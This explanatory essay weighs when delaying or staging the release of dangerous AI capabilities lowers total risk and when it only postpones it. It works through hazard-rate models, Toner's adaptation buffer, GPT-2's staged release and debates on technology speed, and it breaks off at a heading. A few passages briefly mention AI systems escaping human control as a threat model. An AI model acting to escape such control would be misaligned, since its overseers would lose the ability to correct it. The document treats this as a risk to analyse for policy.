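# When Delaying Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Reduces Total Risk, and When It Only Postpones It

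## What it means to delay access, and why people disagree about it

AI developers and governments sometimes delay access to AI capabilities that could help someone attack software, make a pathogen or break encryption, hoping that the world will be better prepared later. Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and withholds it for a year. Software vendors may repair enough code in that time that attackers breach fewer systems in total than if they had had the model from the start. Or vendors may do little, and attackers may breach roughly the same systems a year later. During the year, the two cases look alike because the model does little harm in either.

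People disagree about delaying access partly because they disagree about facts, such as how many attackers a restriction stops, how quickly other models catch up, and what defenders do with the time. They also mean different things by "delay". Access delay is how long a restriction postpones an actor's effective use of a capability. The same restriction might delay an amateur by two years and a foreign intelligence service not at all. It may also delay people who would have used the model to fix software.

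### How developers postpone access

Developers have four main ways to do it, and they often combine them:

- A developer can withhold the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that nobody outside can run or alter a copy.
- It can admit only vetted users, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and if those users are defenders they get a defender-first window, a period in which they have the capability and the public does not.
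- It can stage the release, going from smaller versions to larger ones or from few users to many, with pauses in between.
- It can let everyone in but add safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring, account controls), which delay a misuser for as long as it takes to get round them.

Releasing a model in stages has a practical advantage, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). While the model runs only on hosted servers for a few chosen customers, the developer can update or shut down every instance when a problem turns up. The developer loses that power once the weights are open, because anyone can download and run them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which deters many casual misusers, but that a motivated person can still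 find or keep a copy. A developer who waits can therefore still release the weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. The value of keeping that choice open until more is known is called option value.

### The frontier and the fixed capability

Each of these measures restricts a particular model. The danger comes from a level of ability, and other models can reach the same level.

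Frontier models, the most capable at a given moment, have become steadily more expensive to build. But the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice breach a power grid, keeps falling after somebody first reaches it, because training methods and chips improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing costs. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

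The cost of running a model has dropped faster still. The research group Epoch AI tracked what users pay to match a given score on six benchmarks, and found that the price of GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Across milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, and the steepest falls were the most recent, so they may not persist. Even at 9-fold per year, the same job would cost about $12 after two years, which almost anyone could afford.

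When a capability needs a lot of computing at every use, the expense may not keep it out of poorer attackers' reach for long. The user pays each time, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of a given capability level falls quickly.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score is only a rough guide here. A high exam score doesn't show that a model can help carry out an attack, and a low price helps an attacker only if there is an adequate substitute, meaning another model or route that gives the same capability despite the restriction. Substitutes do tend to appear, though. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

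### Toner's case against indefinite denial

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in April 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued against trying to deny terrorists a fixed capability indefinitely, because as the cost of that capability falls, the authorities have to police more people and more machines every year. She was answering an argument common in AI safety circles, which holds that advanced models will make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people want to carry them out, and that nobody can reliably stop them, so the only remedy is to keep such models from spreading. Toner accepts the premises but not the conclusion. The clearest version of the argument she knew came from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in technical safeguards. She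 thinks each of these measures may have a place.

She illustrates this with a hypothetical in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

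The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It took this much effort even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made nonproliferation somewhat enforceable. AI has something like this bottleneck at the frontier, where a training cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips. Toner therefore finds export controls on chips much more realistic as a way to limit who can build the most advanced systems. Those controls do not stop someone who is running eight chips in a basement.

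But she criticizes opponents of restriction who stop there. If models that terrorists could use are coming, the failure of nonproliferation doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes instead to make the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between time F, when people can clearly foresee a capability, and time W, when it becomes widely available. The buffer lasts W − F.

That gives two ways to lengthen it. One is to move W later through limited restriction, and Toner values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years behind. The other is to move F earlier through better forecasting. Her example is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Only the first way delays access. Moving F earlier adds time to prepare without keeping the capability from anyone, so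 it avoids the main drawback of restriction. Arguments about delay rarely mention this option, which seems odd. Toner thought F had already passed by early 2025 for helping novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to do so.

The value of a buffer depends on what people do during it. Toner, who says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology, suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, and building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have the equivalent. For biology, she lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, producing vaccines faster and stockpiling protective equipment. These are large projects that people would have to carry out during the delay.

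She is also not confident that the strategy will work. If several new kinds of attack became possible within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil, she thinks its chances would be poor. The buffer could also be too short for a single threat. Infrastructure operators might be extremely slow to change, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a discovery would bring W without warning, too late for restrictions on new models to help. Very fast progress makes each month of preparation more valuable, but if the progress is general, it also brings substitutes sooner and so makes each month harder to gain. Toner limits her case to people misusing AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

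She suspects that part of the disagreement is over words. Many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own view. She is probably right about what they want, but that leaves open whether a delay of a year or two does any good.

### Adaptation as a policy of its own

The year before Toner wrote about the buffer, Bernardi and his co-authors had offered an account of how to use one. They separate two kinds of policy. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities developers build and who gets them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm that follows. They compare this to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adjust to the warming that happens anyway. Delaying access is a capability-modifying intervention,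 but the usual justification for it is that someone will use the time to adapt.

In this framework, harm follows a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Adaptation addresses the last three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying the wider impact. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing personal emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret files and sell them abroad. The company can avoid the attack by making staff names and addresses hard to find. It can defend against it by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open the files. It can prepare a remedy by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells. Some of these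 measures can be put in place quickly. Measures against attacks on infrastructure, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid, take much longer, so a three-month restriction does little to help with them.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to work through a cycle of assessing risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring the results. They do not assume that time alone is enough. Some adaptation happens spontaneously, but pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, and societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

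The idea has since gained acceptance. Bengio and colleagues devote a section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to societal resilience, which covers measures that help society resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Adaptation is only one of these four functions, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use the term for the whole effort. Bengio and colleagues call present efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and for most measures there is little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI risks. This makes a delay harder to defend, because it is hard to say how much another month of preparation would reduce risk without knowing how well the preparations work. Policy is still moving ahead of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety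 Research Priorities* (2026), which cites Bernardi on resilience, treats the handling of cyberthreats after Mythos as preparation for the next generation of cyberthreats.

### GPT-2: an early attempt to buy time

Staged release was five years old when Bernardi and colleagues recommended it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It immediately released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, followed nine months after the first. OpenAI hoped the delay would, in the words of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), "buy time" to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse,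 and let society get used to such systems.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the delay, reports that partner universities used the time to study misuse and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but almost no sign of anyone preparing it. Meanwhile, students independently reproduced the model. One decided not to publish his version, but another group published a similar model in August, before OpenAI had released its largest model, partly to show that it could be done.

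Critics objected that the delay postponed benefits as well as harms. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a doctor at Imperial College London who, after the model was released, needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. Without the delay, he or she could have done so months earlier. Independent researchers also found it harder to evaluate a model that was only partly released.

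We cannot tell from GPT-2 whether the delay prevented anything. OpenAI saw little misuse at any stage, so there may have been little to prevent, and it admitted that it could not observe states or sophisticated criminals well. Its judgement that a staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skills and resources is more useful. Sophisticated attackers can find or build a substitute, but opportunistic attackers act only when access is easy, so a delay can deter them for as long as access stays hard.

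A restricted model may not stay hard to obtain for long. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. She estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

### Two claims

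The dispute is about two claims concerning cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens by a stated date. Cumulative risk depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

Supporters of delaying access argue that it lowers total risk because improvement is time-driven, meaning that defences get better over time whether or not attackers have the capability. The hazard rate is then lower when the capability spreads than it would have been a year earlier. Opponents argue that delay only postpones the risk because improvement is exposure-driven, meaning that vendors, hospitals and governments strengthen their defences only once the capability is in wide use and they feel the harm. Restricting access for a year would then leave them as unprepared as before, and the same breaches would begin a year later.

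## The arithmetic of delay: when a later start means less total risk

A small model can show when a year's delay prevents harm and when it only postpones the harm. The model uses the hazard rate, which needs some care because adding up the chances for each year does not give the total chance.

### Hazard, accumulated hazard and the chance of catastrophe

The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of catastrophe at time t, given that none has happened before then. Actuaries use the same idea when they calculate an 80-year-old's chance of dying this year, which applies only to people who have reached 80.

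Suppose the hazard is 0.10 a year for ten years. To find the chance of getting through the decade without a catastrophe, we can divide the decade into 100 equal stretches, each with a 0.01 chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−1), or 36.8%, where exp(x) means 2.718... raised to the power x. The chance of a catastrophe within the ten years is therefore 63.2%, not the 100% we would get by adding the ten yearly chances.

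The same method works when the hazard changes over time. Let h(t) be the hazard at time t. The accumulated hazard, X, is the integral of h(t), or the area under its curve, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−X). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. X is then 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11%.

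The probability, 1 − exp(−X), is only slightly lower than X when X is small, but much lower when X is large, because X has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses "cumulative risk" for X itself, but it is more natural to keep that name for the probability. The choice doesn't affect whether a delay helps, since anything that lowers X also lowers the probability.

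### A model of one delayed release

Suppose a developer has a dangerous model and will release it after a delay of D years. If it released the model today, the hazard would start at h0. Take h0 to be 0.10 a year for illustration.

If nothing improved, the hazard would stay at 0.10 and X would grow without limit. Two kinds of improvement can lower it. Time-driven improvement lowers the hazard at rate k from today, whether or not anyone has the model, which multiplies the hazard at time t by exp(−kt). With k = 0.5, the hazard falls by 39% a year. Exposure-driven improvement lowers the hazard at rate e, starting only on the day of release, so the factor is exp(−e(t − D)).

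The released model may also be more dangerous than the one the developer first held back, because development went on in the meantime. Let this danger grow at rate g during the delay, which adds a factor of exp(gD). For any time t after the release, the hazard is then

h(t) = h0 · exp(gD) · exp(−kt) · exp(−e(t − D)).

Before the release, the model sets the hazard to zero, and so ignores whatever other risks people run while they wait.

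To find the total, measure time from the release instead, and let s = t − D be the number of years since then. The hazard becomes

h = h0 · exp((g − k)D) · exp(−(k + e)s).

The part before the last dot is the hazard on release day. The last factor describes how the hazard falls afterwards, and the area under it, from release day onwards, is 1/(k + e). Multiplying the two gives

X = h0 · exp((g − k)D) / (k + e),

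as long as k + e is greater than zero.

The delay D appears only once. Each extra year of delay multiplies X by exp(g − k), which is less than 1 only if k > g. So delay lowers total risk only if defences improve with time faster than the withheld danger grows.

Exposure-driven improvement cannot make delay reduce total risk. The rate e appears only in the denominator, where it shrinks the total by the same proportion whether the release comes today or in ten years. A higher e makes delay less useful, because it leaves less risk to remove. With k = 0.5 and g = 0, a year's delay reduces risk by 6.7 percentage points if e is zero, but by only 3.6 points if e is 0.5.

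### The numbers

In all four cases below, h0 is 0.10 a year and k + e is 0.5, so an immediate release carries the same risk.

| Case | No delay | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-driven only (k = 0.5, e = 0, g = 0) | 18.1% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Exposure-driven only (k = 0, e = 0.5, g = 0) | 18.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Mixed (k = 0.3, e = 0.2, g = 0) | 18.1% | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Mixed, with growing danger (k = 0.3, e = 0.2, g = 0.5) | 18.1% | 21.7% | 25.8% |

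After an immediate release, the hazard follows the same curve in every case, starting at 0.10 and falling by 39% a year. An observer could estimate k + e from that decline, but not how much of it was k. A year's delay would have saved 6.7 points if the improvement was all time-driven and nothing if it was all exposure-driven. Evidence that harm fell after past releases therefore doesn't settle whether delaying them would have helped. Answering that would require cases in which time passed without exposure, to see whether defences improved anyway.

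In the time-driven case, the first year of delay saves 6.7 points, the second 4.3 and the third 2.7. Each year removes the same fraction of X, but X is smaller each time.

Delay reduces total risk most when defences improve at a moderate rate. With e and g at zero, a year's delay reduces it by 3.7 points if k is 0.1, 6.7 points if k is 0.5, and 4.2 points if k is 2. When improvement is very slow, a catastrophe is likely even with the extra year, and when it is very fast, there is little risk even without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds a related pattern in a model that also counts deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. In that model, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits are best at rates in between, towards the slow end.

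The last row of the table probably overstates the risk of delay. A developer that released its model today would presumably also release the stronger one next year, and the formula omits the risk from that second release. So g should include only the danger that the delay itself adds. Delay could add danger if, for instance, people faced one large jump in capability instead of several small ones, a concern raised in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

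In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whether survival is possible at all depends on how fast danger grows relative to improvements in safety. They multiply a growing level of danger by a safety factor that improves with calendar time, (1 + t) to the power −2. If the danger grows as (1 + t) to the power 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 86%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The consequences of safety improving too slowly are worse here than in the model of a single release, because the danger keeps growing indefinitely instead of stopping on release day.

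### Whether the clock keeps running

All of this assumes that time-driven improvement continues during the delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument covers the case where it doesn't. In their basic model, the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, which includes the ability both to engineer pathogens and to make vaccines. Slowing all technology then keeps the world in each risky state for longer, which can raise the total risk of extinction but not lower it. They conclude that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster progress.

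This seemingly strong case against delay applies to a slowdown of everything, whereas access delay holds back one capability while other work continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that encouraging vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well lower pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. The more defensive work a restriction holds up along with the dangerous capability, the more their argument applies to it. Complacency among defenders would have a similar effect, because it would lower k during the delay.

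Economists who study the regulation of new technologies draw the same distinction between time and exposure. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate learning by waiting, which comes with time, from learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying the technology. They note that earlier papers each assumed only one of the two. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns about the risks over time and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, found that learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can react to them.

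Gans's conclusion goes further than the single-release model, in which delay is useless but not harmful when improvement comes from exposure. Even if a delay leaves total harm unchanged, any benefit it postpones is a loss. Gans also finds that the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse the adoption, which it cannot do with open weights.

These papers are mostly about learning how dangerous a technology is, rather than making it less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo sketch an extension in which waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm. In it, wider use can make the harm harder to reduce, the opposite of exposure-driven improvement. This would make e negative and raise total risk for any release date. The condition for delay to help would still be that k exceeds g, but each year of delay would remove more accumulated hazard.

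### Hazards that never vanish and dangers that end on a date

The formula assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero, but some hazards may not. Suppose the released capability leaves a permanent hazard of 0.01 a year, on top of a part that falls away. Over a thousand years, the permanent hazard adds 10 to X, which by itself makes the chance of catastrophe 99.995%. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, survival in the long run is possible only if X is finite. Any constant permanent hazard makes X infinite, and a delay of fixed length cannot make it finite.

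Delay can still lower the risk of catastrophe by a given date. In the time-driven case, with the floor of 0.01 a year added from release onwards, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years of today is 33.0% without a delay and 26.8% with a year's delay. Most people would still care about that difference even though the risk over ten thousand years is the same.

Measuring risk up to a fixed date can also mislead. In the exposure-driven case, a year's delay leaves the total risk at 18.1%. But the risk within five years of today falls from 16.8% to 15.9%, because the delay pushes a year of hazard past the five-year cutoff. Almost any delay looks useful over a short enough horizon, and over a horizon no longer than the delay, it appears to eliminate the risk. Anyone who claims that a delay reduces risk should therefore specify the date by which it does so and check whether the reduction holds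 for later dates.

The result is different when the danger ends on a fixed date. Suppose attackers with the model could disable an old control system used in many power plants, and the operators have a contract to replace every unit in five years. Until then, the hazard stays at 0.10 a year. X is 0.10 × (5 − D), so each year of delay removes a full year of exposure. The chance of catastrophe is 39.3% with no delay, 33.0% with one year, 25.9% with two and zero with all five.

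Here a one-year delay reduces total risk even though defences are no better at the end of that year than at the start. The delay helps because it brings the release closer to an improvement that was coming anyway, so what defenders finish during a delay isn't the only measure of its value. This works only if the replacement date stays fixed. If the operators respond to the delay by putting off the work for a year, X goes back to 0.5 and the gain disappears.

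In Gan's model, the end date does move. The model concerns an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not misuse, and counts danger only until AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A pause in development postpones that moment, while existing AI remains in use and dangerous. A month's pause therefore adds a month of exposure to the current system, but it also adds safety knowledge, which lowers all the hazard still to come.

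At the start of Gan's scenario, the accumulated hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a pause at the start removes about 0.119 per month, while the extra month of exposure to the current system adds only 0.002. Late in development, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. At the usual level of safety research, this happens from about month 16 of an 18-month path. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause adds risk at any point.

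A delay in access avoids most of that cost, provided the restriction keeps the capability from attackers while it lasts. But the benefit depends just as heavily on the rate of improvement, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the same scenario implies a year of safety research multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. That corresponds to a k of roughly 1.03 a year, twice the highest value in the table above, and would make delay look very attractive. However, Gan worked backwards to this rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of outside safety assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The rate therefore restates an assumption about loss of control, and gives no evidence about how quickly hospitals or software vendors improve their defences.

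### What postponement is worth by itself

If improvement is entirely exposure-driven, the chance of catastrophe is 18.1% with or without a year's delay, but the delay may still be worth something. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. If it came a year later, each of them would live a year longer, ignoring other causes of death. Multiplying those million years by the 18.1% chance gives an expected gain of 181,000 years of life.

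In the time-driven case, a year's delay lowers the risk itself, cutting the chance of the same catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points, which means 67,000 fewer expected deaths. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years. At that figure, the delay saves about 2.7 million expected years of life, roughly fifteen times as many as pure postponement. The ratio would be much smaller if the victims were mostly very old, and much larger if the catastrophe also prevented future generations from existing.

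Postponement also has value to anyone who discounts the future, which means giving less weight to later events. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm that arrives a year later counts for about 3% less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways of releasing a model by adding up discounted benefits and harms. In this kind of calculation, postponing a harm counts as an improvement even if the harm itself is unchanged, though discounting also shrinks any postponed benefits. The calculation can therefore favour a delay that prevents no harm, and a reader who sees only the final ranking could not tell that this had happened.

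Postponement still has value, because a person who is spared an attack this year gains a year. That is a good reason to delay if delaying requires giving up little, but it is a weaker reason than supporters of restriction usually give, and it justifies a smaller sacrifice. People who say that a delay makes the world safer are claiming that fewer catastrophes will ever happen. That is true only if k exceeds g or the danger ends on a date the delay doesn't change.

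### What the model leaves out

The model stops at the first catastrophe. Many harms from AI misuse would be smaller and repeated, such as data thefts or attacks on individual hospitals. For these, h(t) is better read as the expected number of incidents per year and X as the expected total. If an immediate release led to breaches at an initial rate of 100 a year, and k were 0.5 with no other improvement, there would be 200 breaches in all. A year's delay would reduce that to about 121. Delay helps under the same condition as before, but repeated harms give defenders many chances to learn, so exposure-driven improvement may be faster than for a one-time catastrophe.

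The model also has only one attacker and one access delay. Hazards from independent attackers add up, and a restriction may delay only some of those attackers, which a single average delay would hide. Suppose half the initial hazard comes from sophisticated attackers who already have an adequate substitute, and half from opportunistic attackers whom the restriction delays by a year. In the time-driven case, the restriction then lowers total risk from 18.1% to 14.8%, instead of to the 11.4% that would result if it delayed every attacker by a year.

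Adding the hazards is correct only if the attackers succeed or fail independently. Two independent attackers, each with an accumulated hazard of 0.2, create a 33.0% chance of at least one catastrophe. If both rely on the same software flaw, so that either both succeed or neither does, the chance is 18.1%, but the result would be two catastrophes at once, which might overwhelm emergency services that could cope with one.

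The delays may also be linked. Commey assumes an attacker can obtain a substitute by several routes, including theft, independent development and foreign releases, and adds the rates of these routes together. This treats the routes as independent, and Commey explicitly rules out common shocks. A leak of the model's weights would be such a shock, because it would end the delay for every attacker on the same day.

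## When waiting carries risks of its own

The single-release model set the hazard to zero until release day, which leaves out the existing dangers that the technology would reduce. People stay exposed to those dangers while they wait for a safer version. If a country spends another year testing a new vaccine, it may get a safer one, but its people go without protection from the disease for that year.

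### State risks and transition risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. As long as nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. The usual example is the launch of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

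Delay increases a state risk, and it reduces a transition risk only if someone uses the time to make the transition safer. Otherwise, a launch in ten years is as dangerous as a launch today.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk of building superintelligence sooner with the risk of waiting. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For the risks people run while they wait, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks combined and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Together these come to about 0.001% a year, far less than the percentage point that a year of safety research removes.

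The same paper gives a better argument for haste, based on the danger from other new technologies. Synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent it. Nobody knows when that danger will arrive or how large it will be, so it is hard to include in a calculation.

### When to stop waiting

A simple rule says how long to wait. Bostrom credits it to a 2021 model by Binder. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t succeeds, and let r be the background hazard, the chance of catastrophe per year while people wait. Suppose that a successful launch ends the background hazard for good. The chance of surviving until t is exp(−rt), so the chance that everything goes well is

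W(t) = exp(−rt) · p(t).

To see whether a little more waiting helps, take the slope of W:

W′(t) = exp(−rt) · (p′(t) − r · p(t)),

where p′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. The slope is positive as long as p′(t)/p(t) is greater than r. People should therefore keep waiting while the chance of success grows, in proportion to its present size, faster than the background hazard eats into the chance of getting there.

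Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of failing, research reduces that chance at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and the background hazard r is 0.5% a year. At the start, p′/p is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5% a year, which is five times r. The ratio p′/p falls as the remaining risk shrinks, and reaches 0.5% a year after 14.4 years.

| Launch after | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that the launch succeeds | Chance of both |
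|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 97.5% | 87.9% | 85.7% |
| 14.4 years | 93.1% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 30 years | 86.1% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| 50 years | 77.9% | 99.9% | 77.8% |

Launching at the best moment still carries a 4.8% chance of failure. Waiting until year 30 would cut that to 1.0%, but people would lose more to the background hazard than they would gain from the safer launch.

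The best length of wait depends heavily on r. At 0.1% a year it would be 30 years, at 1% it would be 8 years, and above 2.5% the best choice would be to launch immediately. Actors may also face different values of r. A government that expects to lose a war has more to fear from waiting than humanity as a whole does, and might launch much earlier than would be good for everyone else.

The rule also corrects the comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which favours speeding up if each year of waiting adds more than about a 1% risk from other causes. If the chance of success is 50% and rises by one percentage point a year, p′/p is 2%, so the threshold should be about 2%. It is higher because in half of all cases the launch would have failed anyway, so a catastrophe during the wait doesn't change the final outcome.

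The rule is limited because it compares launching now only with launching slightly later. If research were stuck for ten years and then made a breakthrough, following the rule would mean launching today, even though waiting eleven years might be much better.

### Why faster progress can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach their conclusion, that slowing all technology usually doesn't help long-run survival, by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the hazard at that level, and v the speed at which A rises. The world spends 1/v years on each unit of technology, so the accumulated hazard is

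X = ∫ h(A)/v dA.

Crossing a stretch of technology faster reduces the total hazard, X. If the stretch has a hazard of 0.1% a year, crossing it in twenty years adds 0.02 to X, and crossing it in ten adds 0.01.

This holds even if the levels ahead are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then raises the hazard in the short run, and people living at the time might reasonably think it a mistake. But they would have had to pass through those levels anyway, and now they spend less time there. Stopping isn't safe either, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs again.

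The argument for hurrying works only if there is a safe period to reach, and nothing in it so far shows that there is. Without such a period, temporarily speeding up or slowing down makes no difference to total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add safety policy. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, for instance by banning a risky industrial process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. It rises with technology and falls as people give up more. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up a larger share. The hazard rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

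Long-run survival is then possible under two conditions. First, β must exceed α, which means that as technology advances, people can lower the hazard without consuming less. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. Under these conditions, speed has another benefit, because the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to protect it now.

In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden leap ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing all technology for one year at today's hazard would add 0.001 to X, the accumulated hazard, and lower the chance of survival by less than 0.07 points. Even that freeze would improve the chance of survival overall if it somehow cut the remaining accumulated hazard by a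 quarter of one percent. So the argument gives stronger support to the claim that a general slowdown adds risk than to the claim that a short one adds much risk.

The result changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the hazard also grows with speed, in proportion to v^ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level but multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ, so without any safety policy the total, X, changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts X by 29%. If ζ is 2, it doubles X. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, as in a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when people try it. A permanent halt would be safest here, since the remaining technologies would never arrive.

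Safety policy can widen the range of ζ over which acceleration lowers risk. With the values in the simulation, acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 5, but only after people have begun giving up consumption for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation. Until then, the threshold is still 1. Acceleration is also more favourable when one safety measure can cover many experiments. For example, wastewater monitoring can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

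### When a short, targeted delay would be better

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their argument does not justify leaving risky technologies unregulated, because growth makes the world safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

A short delay to one capability could lower long-run risk if any of these assumptions fails badly enough:

- **All technologies speed up or slow down together.** A restriction on one hacking model can leave vaccine research and software repair almost untouched.
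- **The danger depends mainly on the level of technology.** If it comes from capabilities arriving too quickly, with ζ above 1 and little safety policy in place, going slower reduces it.
- **Governments respond optimally.** If legislators need three years to pass a law however urgent the danger is, a delay gives them time that faster growth would not.

The first assumption is the easiest to doubt, because a well-designed access restriction is meant to make it false. The third also looks doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even if they give the distant future no special weight.

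Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, raises a different doubt about speeding up progress. If humanity will end on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at a later, possibly much better one. But if some future invention is bound to destroy humanity soon after its discovery, advancing progress by a year also brings the end forward by a year. Since we know little about which case applies, he suggests either finding out more or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Holding back an offensive capability while defensive work continues is one way to do the latter.

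### Bostrom's surgery analogy

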